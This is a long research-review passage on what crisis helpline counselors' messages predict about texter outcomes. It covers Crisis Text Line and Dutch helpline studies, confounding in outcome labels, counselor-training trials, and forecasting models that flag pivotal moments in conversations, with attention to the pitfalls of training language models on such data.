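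In its public summary, Crisis Text Line advises counselors to match the texter's message length, reading level, formality, pace and emotional tone. It also tells them to use positive language and avoid talking about themselves or overusing templates. It cautions that a statistically significant link may not be large enough to act on. The advice on formality doesn't quite follow from the results, because counselors who wrote more formally than the texter tended to get better ratings.

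The two strongest results, for positive tone and for matching the texter's tone, may partly be one result. Write *C* for the counselor's average valence and *T* for the texter's, and suppose that the gap is *C* − *T*. With *s*₁ and *s*₂ as the standard deviations of *C* and of the gap, the two terms in the regression are

0.428 · *C*/*s*₁ − 0.422 · (*C* − *T*)/*s*₂

If *s*₁ and *s*₂ were equal, *C* would almost cancel out, leaving about 0.42 · *T*/*s*₂. Texters who wrote more positively would then give better ratings, and the counselor's tone would hardly matter. The gap probably varies more than the counselor's tone does, so *C* won't cancel completely. But the regression has no separate measure of the texter's valence, so these two terms can stand in for it. Buda and colleagues similarly warn that counselors may write more positively because the texter already feels better.

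The result for affirmations also depends on a weak detector. In testing, only 46% of the sentences it marked as affirmations were affirmations, and it found 42% of the real ones. It found none of the open questions. It was much better at recognizing self-disclosure, so the finding that texters respond less well to remarks like "I've also been in situations where..." is more reliable. Counting "I" and "me" is cruder because it doesn't distinguish counselors describing their own troubles from counselors saying "I have your back."

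Buda and colleagues repeated the analysis for separate racial, ethnic and gender groups and found that different measurements mattered in different groups, and none mattered in the smallest. Small samples and overlapping measurements must explain some of this, but the differences are a reason not to assume that one style suits every texter.

Althoff and colleagues' results partly conflict with the advice to match the texter's message length. When a texter opened with a short message, all counselors tended to write more than the texter had, and successful counselors wrote more than less successful ones. A possible but untested explanation is that a texter who opens with five words needs a fuller reply to feel safe saying more, while one who sends short messages throughout finds long replies tiring.

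The same researchers also measured how closely counselors echoed texters' small grammatical words, such as articles and prepositions. For each type of word, they calculated

*P*(reply contains it | previous message contains it) − *P*(reply contains it)

Successful counselors echoed the texter slightly less than the others did, with an average of 0.029 versus 0.032. The difference is tiny but statistically significant. People with more power in a conversation usually echo less, and Althoff and colleagues suggest that successful counselors have more control over where the conversation goes. Matching a texter's tone and pace differs from copying their grammar, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other on this point.

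### What comes before a fall in distress

The studies so far evaluate whole conversations or counselors, while *Empath* evaluates individual counselor messages in 2,478 grief conversations with Black texters. It sorts each message into one of eight strategies and, for each strategy, averages the change in the texter's distress score right after the message.

| Strategy | Share of counselor messages | Average change in the texter's distress |
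|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 37.4% | Falls |
| Question | 24.3% | Rises slightly |
| Suggestions | 12.1% | Falls |
| Restatement or paraphrase | 6.3% | Rises slightly |
| Reflection of feelings | 5.0% | Falls a little |
| Information | 3.5% | Falls the most |

The remaining messages were self-disclosures, at 0.6%, or fitted no other category. The estimate for information is uncertain because counselors gave it so rarely.

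*Empath* states that it is not calling questions and restatements ineffective. Both often invite the texter to say more, clarify the situation or keep the conversation open long enough for distress to fall.

This reasoning is persuasive, and a similar argument applies to strategies that seem to reduce distress. Counselors usually offer information near the end of a conversation, when the texter may already be calmer. In one paraphrased exchange, a counselor tells a texter about an online community for people who have lost a child, and the texter replies, "Thank you so much!" A message like that would score very low on distress even if the texter were only being polite. A model trained to reduce distress in the next message could therefore learn to stop asking questions and offer resources early.

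*Empath* contrasts this exchange with one written by a language model, where the counselor lists a crisis line and an emergency room. Both counselors are giving information, but only the first counselor's reply fits the texter's loss. The categories also allow only one strategy per message, so a message that reflects a feeling and then asks a question doesn't fit neatly into either category. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that 64% of counselor messages had several sentences, and about half of these contained both a sentence that looked back and one that moved forward.

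#### Evidence from a Dutch helpline

Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, used a more direct measure of change at 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline. 6,903 people answered nine questions about suicidal urges, hopelessness and similar risks before and after their chats. A chat counted as improved if the total risk score fell at all, so a one-point drop and a large one got the same label.

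A model given both sides of the chat predicted improvement with 68% accuracy. In the chats that it classified correctly and with confidence, Salmi and colleagues identified the counselor messages that most influenced its predictions, partly by removing messages one at a time and seeing how the prediction changed. Two of the helpline's psychologists then described what those messages had in common.

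In chats that improved, counselors often praised or encouraged the person, or thought along with them and offered practical steps suited to their situation. Less often, they asked open questions or asked what the person wanted to do. In chats that didn't improve, the most common pattern was an early ending in which the counselor sent the person elsewhere. Others involved apologies for slow replies on a busy night, prewritten lists of coping options, or a counselor who did not seem to be listening.

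Some of these messages probably resulted from how the chat was going. Salmi and colleagues noticed that counselors in improved chats often thanked the person for a compliment, which they could do only after the person had been pleased with something. A counselor who refers someone to emergency services may also be responding correctly to danger that no wording could have removed. A model trained on these labels would have to learn that a chat can be scored as unimproved even when the counselor made the right decision.

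### How the findings depend on the label

The table below compares the main findings by outcome label. "Weak" means the behavior was not among Buda and colleagues' 15 strongest measurements, and a dash means the study had no clear result.

| Counselor behavior | Texter felt better | Texter found it helpful | Counselor seemed concerned | Risk score improved | Less distress in next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
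| Thanking, affirming or reassuring | Better | Better, indirectly | Better | Better | Better |
| Stock or repetitive wording | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | – |
| Suggestions and problem solving | Better | Slightly worse, indirectly | Weak | Better if tailored | Better |
| Questions | Better for early suicide checks | Slightly worse, indirectly | Weak | Better if open | Slightly worse |
| Reflecting or restating | Better | Better | Weak | – | Mixed |

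The indirect entries come from Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, who scored affirmations as replies that look back in the conversation, and most questions and problem solving as replies that move it forward.

Affirmation has the most consistent support. Salmi and colleagues also cite a study of a Canadian text helpline in which reinforcing a person's strengths or positive actions predicted better scores. Spahn and colleagues report that this study covered only 146 users. Apart from the Dutch and Canadian studies, the evidence comes mostly from Crisis Text Line. That includes Althoff and colleagues' data, since Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil describe those counselors as working in the same setting as the ones they studied. Counselors at one service have similar training, and conscientious counselors may follow all of it more closely. Thanking the texter could therefore be a sign of a careful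 counselor without itself helping much.

The labels differ most on questions and suggestions, where a model would need the most guidance. Counselors who keep to what the texter has said do better on helpfulness ratings. When the label is distress in the texter's next message, counselors do better if they reassure and make suggestions, and worse if they ask questions. A developer who chooses one of these labels would also be choosing a style of counseling, possibly without realizing it.

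None of these behaviors predicts much about a single conversation. Althoff and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of good and bad conversations, showing it the first 80% of each. Its score is the chance that it would rank a random good conversation above a random bad one, so guessing scores 0.5:

| What the model could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Counselor's hedges, checks, pace, tone and similar habits | 0.606 |
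| The same, plus the counselor's words and word pairs | 0.652 |
| The same, plus the texter's words and word pairs | 0.708 |

Adding the texter's words improved the prediction more than adding the counselor's did. Without the texter's words, the model's score rose to 0.716 when its input spanned the whole conversation, because counselors write things like "I'm glad you feel better" at the end, which predict a good outcome extremely well but don't help cause it.

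The Dutch helpline has tried training its counselors in motivational interviewing, a style that includes many of the recommended behaviors. In a non-randomized trial with 756 visitors and 55 counselors, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, compared counselors trained this way with others who used the service's existing five-phase approach. Visitors in both groups improved, but Spahn and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups. The existing approach may already have included much of what helps, and newly trained counselors may not yet have mastered motivational interviewing.

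## Separating the counselor's effect from the texter's situation

Suppose that two counselors, Jo and Kim, are equally good. With either of them, 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard cases end well. Each takes 100 conversations, but Jo gets mostly easy cases and Kim mostly hard ones:

| Counselor | Easy cases | Hard cases | Good endings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 80 | 20 | 72 + 8 | 80% |
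| Kim | 20 | 80 | 18 + 32 | 50% |

The whole 30-point gap comes from the texters' situations. If Jo writes breezily and Kim writes slowly and carefully, a reward model trained on the raw outcome labels would tend to score breezy replies higher. A policy trained on those scores could learn to be breezy with everyone, including people in danger. Fine-tuning a model only on the 130 conversations that ended well would not avoid the problem, because Jo handled 62% of them and 69% are easy cases, compared with half of all conversations.

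Confounding can even reverse a ranking. If Kim succeeded in 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, she would be better than Jo with both kinds of texter, but her overall success rate would still be 59%, below Jo's 80%.

A service can try to separate the counselor's effect from the texter's situation by comparing conversations of similar difficulty, but it can judge difficulty only from what it can see, such as the subject of the conversation or the texter's opening words. Someone who opens with "bad day" may be mildly fed up or may have a plan to die.

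### Sending a texter to one counselor instead of another

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tackled this problem in their 2020 study of Crisis Text Line counselors. They did not ask which replies work. They asked a narrower question: how would the outcome change if the service sent a conversation to a counselor with different habits? They call this difference the allocation effect:

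D(τᴶ, τᴷ) = E[*Y* | *T* = τᴶ] − E[*Y* | *T* = τᴷ]

Here *Y* is the outcome, E denotes expected value, and *T* is a counselor's tendency, such as usually writing long messages. Jo's tendency is τᴶ and Kim's is τᴷ.

The simplest estimate is Jo's success rate minus Kim's, but each rate comes only from the texters that counselor met. With *A* = J for Jo's texters and *A* = K for Kim's, the simple estimate will on average equal

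(E[*Y* | τᴶ, *A* = J] − E[*Y* | τᴷ, *A* = J]) + (E[*Y* | τᴷ, *A* = J] − E[*Y* | τᴷ, *A* = K])

The part before the plus sign compares the two tendencies on the same texters, which is what the service wants to know. The part after it is the bias, which is how much better someone with Kim's tendency would do with Jo's texters than with Kim's own. In the example, the real difference is 80 − 80 = 0 points and the bias is 80 − 50 = 30 points.

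Random assignment removes this bias on average. Crisis Text Line assigns texters at random, but only among the counselors on shift, and counselors choose their shifts. Texters differ by time of day. About 28% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts at the morning peak, compared with 22% in the afternoon. From midnight to 6 a.m., 75% of conversations closed properly instead of ending in disengagement, compared with 68% from noon to 6 p.m.

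Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counselors only within shifts that both had worked. They defined a shift as a six-hour block on a given weekday within a three-month period. Both counselors drew from the same pool of texters, so the researchers did not need to know why texters at 3 a.m. differ from those at other times.

A second bias arises because texters influence what counselors write. Counselors say "you're welcome" after texters thank them, and grateful texters probably give better ratings. A counselor who happened to get many grateful texters would say it often and would seem more skilled, even if the phrase had no effect. Researchers can reduce this bias by studying only the start of each conversation, before the texter has had much influence, but then they miss most of what counselors do.

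Zhang and colleagues instead measured each counselor's habits in even-numbered conversations and outcomes in odd-numbered ones. Getting grateful texters by chance in one half does not make a counselor more likely to get them in the other, so a link between habits in one half and outcomes in the other should reflect something lasting. That could still be the counselor's working hours, since someone who always works nights meets night-time texters in both halves. The split therefore has to be combined with the comparison within shifts.

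### How much of the association remained

The researchers tested whether six simple habits were associated with the texter finding the conversation helpful and with the conversation closing properly. They measured each association with Kendall's tau, which compares all pairs of counselors. Tau is the share of pairs in which the counselor with more of the habit had better outcomes, minus the share in which that counselor had worse outcomes. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.1 means that the counselor with more of the habit had better outcomes in 55% of pairs and worse outcomes in 45%.

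The association between conversation length and proper closing was the most misleading, because a conversation that breaks off early is bound to be shorter. Properly closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and disengaged ones 20.0, and counselors with longer conversations also had a much higher share of proper closings. The association shrank greatly once the researchers measured length and closing in separate conversations, and within shifts it was no longer statistically significant.

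Counselors' messages were also more positive in conversations that texters rated as helpful, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to circumstances, such as texters who were easier to help from the start. This is a reason to doubt the strong association that Buda and colleagues found between positive tone and perceived concern. However, Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study measured tone with the error-prone VADER word list, so a better measure might still detect a benefit.

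Writing longer messages and using words similar to the texter's looked more promising for ratings after both corrections. Missing ratings probably did not distort this comparison much, because how often a counselor's texters left ratings was almost unrelated to how good those ratings were (tau = 0.02).

#### Simulating a new allocation

Zhang and colleagues next tried to predict which of two counselors would have better outcomes in a shift they shared. They trained simple models on half the counselors and tested them on the other half. The models used each counselor's first 40 conversations to predict outcomes in the next 40. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

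| Information from the first 40 conversations | Accuracy for helpful ratings | Accuracy for proper closings |
|---|---|---|
| The counselor's habits | 56.6% | 50.8% |
| The counselor's past results on the same outcome | 53.1% | 51.6% |

Counselors' habits predicted their future ratings better than their past ratings did. One likely reason is that habits are visible in every conversation, while 40 conversations yield only about 12 ratings.

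The researchers then simulated giving all of a shift's conversations to its highest-ranked counselors by comparing the outcomes those counselors had already achieved with the outcomes of the whole shift. Choosing the top quarter of counselors by their habits raised the share of helpful ratings in 74% of the 55 shifts the researchers could analyze, but it did not significantly improve proper closings across 138 shifts.

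This shows some promise, but the simulation assumes that the chosen quarter of counselors could take about four times as many conversations without doing worse, which is doubtful for volunteers handling conversations about suicide. Assignment within shifts is also not perfectly random, because the service prioritizes clear cases of suicidal thoughts and lets experienced counselors handle several conversations at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the simulation as a check to run before a real experiment.

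### What random assignment leaves unsettled

If texters reach counselors at random, lasting differences in outcomes between counselors should reflect the counselors themselves. When Nguyen and colleagues checked the LLM judge, a counselor's average scores from two interleaved sets of 25 conversations had a correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.009 for sets from different counselors. The researchers do not report comparing counselors within shifts, so some of the 0.45 correlation may come from counselors regularly working the same shifts.

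A correlation between averages can make single conversations seem more informative than they are. If *ρ* is the share of variation in single scores that goes with the counselor, two averages of *n* conversations should correlate at about

*r* = *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *r* = 0.45 and *n* = 25, *ρ* is about 0.03, so only about 3% of the variation between conversations is associated with which counselor took them. This doesn't mean that replies hardly matter, because the other 97% includes differences between one counselor's better and worse conversations, as well as the texters' situations and the judge's mistakes. By the same formula, raising the correlation to 0.8 would take about 120 conversations in each average, but only 23% of the counselors in the data had more than 125 conversations in total.

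Random assignment also determines only who talks to whom, so what a counselor writes in the twelfth message still depends on the eleven before it. Suppose that easy and hard cases are equally common, that every counselor asks directly about suicide in 70% of hard cases and 10% of easy ones, and that asking has no effect on the outcome. With the success rates from the first example, 46% of conversations in which the counselor asked would end well, compared with 78% of the others. Asking would look very harmful despite the random assignment, and a policy trained on these labels could learn not to ask.

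Adjusting for the texter's apparent state just before the question would help, but the text reveals that state imperfectly. The counselor's earlier replies also affect that state. If a good early reply calmed the texter, comparing only texters who were equally calm by the tenth message would hide that reply's benefit.

### Choosing counselors and teaching them

Even with a perfect estimate of the allocation effect, a service would not know what to teach its counselors. A texter assigned to a counselor who writes long messages is also exposed to that counselor's other traits. Zhang and colleagues point out that long messages may simply be a sign of eloquence, in which case telling every counselor to write more would achieve little.

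The same problem arises when training a language model. A developer who rewards long messages will get them, perhaps full of padding. Fine-tuning on whole conversations by counselors who did well within their shifts would be closer to choosing a counselor, because the model would copy many habits at once, including some that nobody had measured. The model might still copy the counselors' phrases without learning when to use them.

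To learn whether teaching a habit helps, researchers have to change what people do and measure the results. Trials with human helpers are the closest available evidence, although a person may respond to training quite differently from a model.

### Training on two helplines

Training counselors improved outcomes in a randomized trial on the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* (Gould, Cross and colleagues, 2013) used 1,507 monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal people to 17 centers. Callers whose counselor had received the training were more likely to improve during the call, both in how hopeful they felt and in how depressed, overwhelmed and suicidal they were.

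Yet the counselors' recorded behavior changed little. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), a summary of the trial, reports that trained counselors kept callers on the phone longer and did more to explore their reasons for living. They were no more likely to show empathy or build rapport, and they did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly.

Callers improved more when counselors explored reasons for living and discussed friends or family who could help, but the trial did not randomize these topics separately. A caller who is already less set on dying may find it easier to talk about reasons to live, so this finding is open to the same confounding as ordinary transcripts.

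In the Dutch trial of motivational interviewing, Janssen and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. After about seven hours of workshops, with optional coaching, 93% of counselors' responses were consistent with the method. Visitors' urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but the two approaches differed by only 0.03 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 points in favor of motivational interviewing to 0.30 points against it, so a large benefit is unlikely, although the trial was not randomized.

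One explanation is that only 40% of the visitors' relevant remarks favored change, compared with a benchmark of 78%. The counselors had learned the techniques but weren't getting the intended response. A developer could similarly train a model to produce recommended kinds of reply and mistakenly count that as success.

### Trials of AI feedback and practice

Most trials of newer training tools measure only the helper's behavior, which can be enough to show that people learn a skill. In *Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills*, a randomized study with 71 trainees at telephone emergency services in four European countries, outside raters scored simulated calls with an actor. The 36 trainees who had completed the course showed significantly better listening skills than the 35 still waiting for it.

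Replacing the actor with a language model makes practice cheaper, but novices may learn the wrong lesson from practice alone. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) randomized 94 novices to practice with a simulated patient, either with or without AI feedback. Each novice had a ten-minute chat before the 20-minute practice and another afterwards. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of the novice's messages with each feature.

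| Feature of the message | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15.0 |
| Strong reflection | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong question | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 |
| Poor suggestion | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 |

Only the difference in empathy between the groups is statistically significant. The feedback group improved significantly in reflections and questions, but the group that practiced alone may have improved nearly as much, so the trial does not show that feedback caused the improvement.

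Louie and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the fall in empathy. The simulated patients objected to suggestions but reacted much the same to empathetic and unempathetic messages. Novices who practiced alone could therefore learn to make fewer bad suggestions, but they got no sign that empathy mattered. Their confidence in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings still rose.

The trial had no group without AI practice and avoided scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Automatic classifiers scored the messages. The researchers trained them largely on the same expert-annotated data as the feedback model, so the feedback group may partly have learned what those experts liked.

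This problem is more serious in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026). In the study, 43 novice counselors answered ten resistant client messages and then revised their answers. The 22 who received AI scores and explanations improved significantly more than the 21 who received no feedback. But the model that gave the feedback also scored the revisions, so the result shows that people can use a model's advice to raise the scores that model gives them. The study did not test the counselors on new messages without help.

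Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) added human judges in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*. They recruited 300 members of TalkLife, an online peer support platform, and randomly assigned them to write replies with or without an AI tool that suggested sentences to insert or replace. Each member answered ten existing posts. Average empathy, scored automatically from 0 to 6, was 1.77 with the tool and 1.48 without it, an increase of about 20%.

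Other TalkLife users preferred the AI-assisted replies 46.9% of the time and the unassisted ones 37.4% of the time, and otherwise rated them equal. The assisted replies won about 56% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is a modest advantage.

The reported gain was larger, at 38.9%, among members who said they found it hard to write replies. Sharma and colleagues asked about this only at the end, after the tool could have affected members' answers, so randomization does not fully protect this comparison from bias. They also excluded posts about suicide and self-harm, and did not measure whether the replies helped the people who wrote the posts.

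Helpers' opinions are not a safe substitute for outcomes. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026), 69.6% of surveyed crisis counselors agreed that an AI copilot had improved their skills. The survey had no randomized comparison, so it cannot establish how the copilot affected their work.

### Randomizing within a conversation

A micro-randomized trial repeatedly assigns the same person to different conditions. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, used this design with 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. After each practice session, the software randomly assigned one of four review activities. Students reflected on either the whole session or particular replies, with or without AI feedback. They did this a median of seven times.

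Students rated AI feedback with reflection on particular replies at 5.90 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.61 for reflection on the whole session without feedback. But after the feedback activity, which they rated highest, the share of strong questions in their next session fell by about 13 percentage points. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying other techniques. The fall could also be chance, because the researchers tested four skills and the confidence interval nearly reached zero.

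A crisis service could adapt this design to the problem that random assignment leaves unsolved. At a chosen kind of moment, software could randomly offer the counselor one of two drafts, both acceptable to a supervisor, so the texter's situation would not influence which draft the counselor saw. Counselors would have to be free to reject the draft, so researchers should compare outcomes by the draft offered rather than the message sent. Otherwise, the counselor's judgment about the texter would reintroduce the confounding.

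Such a trial would be large but possible. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 72% of conversations closed properly. With one randomized offer per conversation, the trial would need about 15,500 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 74% at the usual significance threshold. That is about 1% of the contacts Crisis Text Line received in 2025. Detecting a rise to 73% would take about four times as many conversations.

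## Tracing an outcome back to single replies

A developer training a language model on outcome labels has to decide how much credit each of a counselor's fourteen or so replies should get for how the conversation ended. The simplest rule gives them all the same credit. This can work with enough conversations, because a kind of reply that helps should appear more often in conversations that end well. But learning is slow, because each helpful reply gets the same credit as a dozen others that may have done nothing or even done harm.

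Researchers who train models for emotional support have the same problem. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for such conversations, notes that one conversation can contain replies that improve the user's state and replies that worsen it, and that a final reward can't separate them. It instead simulates a user and updates the user's emotional state after every reply. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge how far each reply moves a simulated user toward feeling supported. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 84.2 on their main test, compared with 73.6 for a standard method that uses one score per conversation. However, they adapted their training environment from that test.

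Researchers who work with real crisis conversations have to estimate from the text how the texter was doing at each point, because a real texter has no score that changes after each message.

### Forecasting the ending after every message

They do this with a forecaster, a model that predicts partway through a conversation how it will end. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) introduced an early one for online discussions that may turn into personal attacks. The model updates its forecast after every comment, because nobody knows in advance how long a discussion will last or when an attack will come.

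*Hanging in the Balance* applies the idea to texters who disengage. The researchers took 5,000 Crisis Text Line conversations, matched each disengaged one with a successful one of the same length, and cut the last three turns, which often reveal the ending. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict which conversations ended in disengagement. After any message, the resulting forecaster gives the probability that the texter will disengage. It predicted 73% of endings correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

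This is a good result for the field. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 13 models forecast personal attacks on Reddit. The version of RoBERTa used in the crisis study reached 68.6%, and the best model reached 71.0%. But these figures are for whole conversations. Tran and colleagues explain that only the last message before the outcome has a reliable label, so nobody can directly check whether a 40% forecast at the eighth message was right.

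They did measure how often a forecaster predicted an attack and later withdrew the prediction. RoBERTa withdrew a prediction correctly in 7.5% of conversations and wrongly in 5.9%, so only 56% of its withdrawals were correct, in data where half the conversations ended in an attack. Crediting single replies relies on changes in the forecast, which look less reliable than the overall accuracy suggests.

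One cause may be the way researchers train forecasters. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, point out that most forecasters train on conversations cut off just before their end but then have to make a forecast after every message. This biases them toward detecting immediate tension. In Reddit arguments, the best model's estimate of the risk fell right after 61% of its alerts. When nine volunteers did the same task, their estimates fell after only 24% of their alerts. *Hanging in the Balance* also trained its forecaster on nearly complete conversations, after finding that this worked best, so the forecaster may overreact to a bad moment from which the texter would have recovered.

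RoBERTa also normally reads at most 512 tokens, or pieces of words. An average Crisis Text Line conversation has more than 600 words, so by the end the forecaster probably can't read all of it.

### Pivotal moments

*Hanging in the Balance* uses the forecaster to look for pivotal moments, when the outcome depends heavily on what the counselor writes next. It adapts the idea from economists' work on suspense. A chess position, for example, is suspenseful if the likely next moves would lead to very different chances of winning.

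At each texter message, a second model called the simulator writes ten replies that a counselor might plausibly send, each of up to 60 tokens. The team fine-tuned the simulator on 10,000 conversations. The forecaster then reads the conversation ten times, each time with a different simulated reply added, and gives ten probabilities of disengagement. Their variance measures how pivotal the moment is:

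PIV*ₖ* = Var [ P(disengagement | *u*₁ … *uₖ*, *u′*) ]

Here *u*₁ to *uₖ* are the messages so far and *u′* is a simulated reply. This example uses five replies instead of ten to keep the arithmetic short. If the forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the variance is 0.052. If they are 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, it is 0.0002. The average risk is 50% in both cases, but in the second the forecast hardly depends on the reply.

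The team also tried a simpler measure they call range, which is how much the ten replies differ in meaning. Its weakness is that very different replies can lead to the same outcome. For example, the question "What is your name?" has thousands of possible answers, but hardly any of them affect how the conversation turns out.

The variance can be misleading too, because some simulated replies are worse than anything a trained counselor would be likely to send. In a published example, a texter is afraid that an adult will tell her parents about her suicidal thoughts, and one of the ten replies begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean by your last message." A few replies like this could make an ordinary moment look pivotal. And because the simulator imitates typical counselors, the variance will be low if every typical reply fails, even though an unusual reply might have helped.

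The variance also tends to be higher when the forecast is near 50%. Suppose that a good reply divides the odds of disengagement by 2.7 and a bad one multiplies them by 2.7. From a forecast of 50%, the two replies lead to 27% and 73%, with a variance of 0.053. From a forecast of 95%, they lead to 88% and 98%, with a variance of 0.003. The replies change the odds by the same factor in both cases, but the variance is almost twenty times as high in the first.

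### Checking the moments

The team calculated the variance throughout 1,000 other conversations and compared the tenth of moments with the highest variance to the tenth with the lowest. Counselors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal. Their replies were not significantly longer, so typing time doesn't explain the difference. Ranking moments by the range measure instead showed no such difference in response times.

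This is useful evidence because the forecaster had no access to response times, and it suggests that the method finds messages that are harder to answer. But a message can be hard to answer even if the answer has little effect on the texter.

The team also checked whether conversations changed course more at these moments. They compared the forecast before the counselor's reply with the forecast after the texter's next message. The forecast moved much more after pivotal moments, and about equally often in each direction. This check is less independent, because the same forecaster identified the moments and measured the changes. If the forecaster is sensitive to small differences at some point in a conversation, both the value used to identify the moment and the measured change will be large. The change also reflects the texter's next message, which may contain news that has little to do with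 the counselor's reply.

At pivotal moments, the forecast improved more often in conversations that ended well than in those that ended in disengagement. This difference was larger at more pivotal moments. The researchers argue that the finding is not circular, because they calculate their measures without using the actual outcome.

Even so, a well-calibrated forecaster would produce the same pattern if counselors' replies had no effect at all. Suppose that the forecast is 50% and is equally likely to move to 20% or 80%, for reasons unrelated to the counselor. In 100 such conversations, 50 move to 80%, and 40 of those end in disengagement. The other 50 move to 20%, and 10 of those end in disengagement. So 40 of the 50 failures came after a rise in the forecast. More generally, if *p* is the current forecast and *V* is the variance of the next one, the average rise among conversations that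 end in disengagement is

*V* / *p*

This is 0.18 in the example, but it would be 0.0008 if the forecast could move only to 48% or 52%. The more a calibrated forecast moves, the more it moves toward the actual outcome, whatever caused the movement. *Hanging in the Balance* says its results do not establish a causal link and calls for controlled experiments.

### What texters write at these moments

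At the most pivotal moments, texters often said they didn't know what to do, asked for advice ("What should I do now?"), or disclosed something painful, such as self-harm or past trauma. At the least pivotal moments, they gave background, thanked the counselor, or mentioned a plan, such as seeing a doctor. Late in conversations that failed, the least pivotal messages also included signs of resignation, such as "I already tried everything, okay?" The researchers suggest that a texter who writes this may no longer be open to other options. Such a message could also be one of the cases where the usual replies fail but a better one exists.

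A texter may be in danger even when a message scores low. One of the least pivotal messages was "I've been planning to do this for at least a week," and another described chest pain. The researchers suggest that counselors tend to answer some disclosures in similar ways, which would keep the variance low. Training a model only on pivotal moments could therefore leave out some of the replies that matter most for safety.

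### Downturns and the counselors who improve

Nguyen and colleagues used a forecaster built in the same way to study which volunteers get better with experience. They started with conversations that their LLM judge had scored 1 or 2 out of 5. In each one, they looked for the counselor reply around which the forecast worsened most. For a reply at turn *k*, the worsening is

RD*ₖ* = P(disengagement | *u*₁ … *uₖ₊₁*) − P(disengagement | *u*₁ … *uₖ₋₁*)

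If the forecast is 35% before the reply and 60% after the texter's answer, RD is 0.25. The moment with the highest RD is the conversation's downturn. In one paraphrased example, a texter wrote that they had wanted to die for a week. The counselor praised their openness and asked for their first name. The method marked this moment as the downturn, and the texter later left suddenly.

The method selects a downturn in every conversation that ended badly, even if the counselor did nothing wrong. The phrases most typical of texters' messages just before a downturn were introductions such as "my name is", followed by statements such as "want to die". Many downturns may therefore come early, when the forecaster has little text and a single message can change the forecast a lot.

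In another group of downturns, texters asked whether they were talking to a real person. A chatbot would have to answer differently from a human, so these human replies would be poor training examples for it.

#### Describing how a counselor has changed

Nguyen and colleagues selected 1,488 counselors, half from the quarter who improved most over their careers and half from the quarter who improved least. They paired counselors whose early conversations had gone about equally well, so that the method could not succeed just by detecting who had started badly.

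For each downturn in a counselor's first 50 conversations, the researchers searched the counselor's latest 50 for the moment when the texter's last two messages were most similar to those at the downturn. A language model then summarized how the counselor's replies had changed between the two sets of moments. A second model, the classifier, used the summary to predict whether the counselor had improved. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on counselors it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%.

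| Early moments | Later moments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Downturns | Similar | 59.2% |
| Downturns | Random | 58.9% |
| Random, from failed conversations | Similar | 55.7% |
| Largest drops in sentiment | Similar | 54.6% |
| Downturns, after reinforcement learning | Similar | 65.1% |

Downturns gave better results than random moments or drops in sentiment, so the forecaster seems to find replies that are informative about a counselor. Matching them with similar later moments added only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the advantage apparently comes from choosing which moments to examine in the early conversations.

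An ordinary summary can include trivial changes, such as a switch from "hello" to "hi". Nguyen and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer, with the reward

*r* = logit(correct answer) − logit(wrong answer)

A logit is the raw score that the classifier gives an answer before converting the scores to probabilities. The reward is higher when a summary makes the classifier more confident in the right answer about whether the counselor improved. The researchers then alternated between training the classifier on the new summaries and retraining the summarizer, which raised the accuracy to 65.1%.

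Part of that accuracy may come from the texters. Counselors in the improved group had better late conversations by definition, and texters who are responding well are easier to answer warmly. A summary could reflect this warmth even if the counselor would have replied to a difficult texter the same way as before.

#### Predicting improvement

The study's main task avoids this problem by using only the first 50 conversations to predict who will improve later. The researchers compared each early downturn with a similar moment soon afterwards and applied the summarizer and classifier they had already trained. The predictions were right 61.9% of the time. A classifier given the counselor's messages from failed conversations reached 57.5%, and one given only the messages at downturns reached 60.3%.

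Modeling how counselors adapt therefore improved accuracy by 1.6 points over using their downturn messages alone. The test included only about 300 counselors, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 67%, and the 1.6-point gain could easily be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues describe the gains as modest and do not consider the system ready for use.

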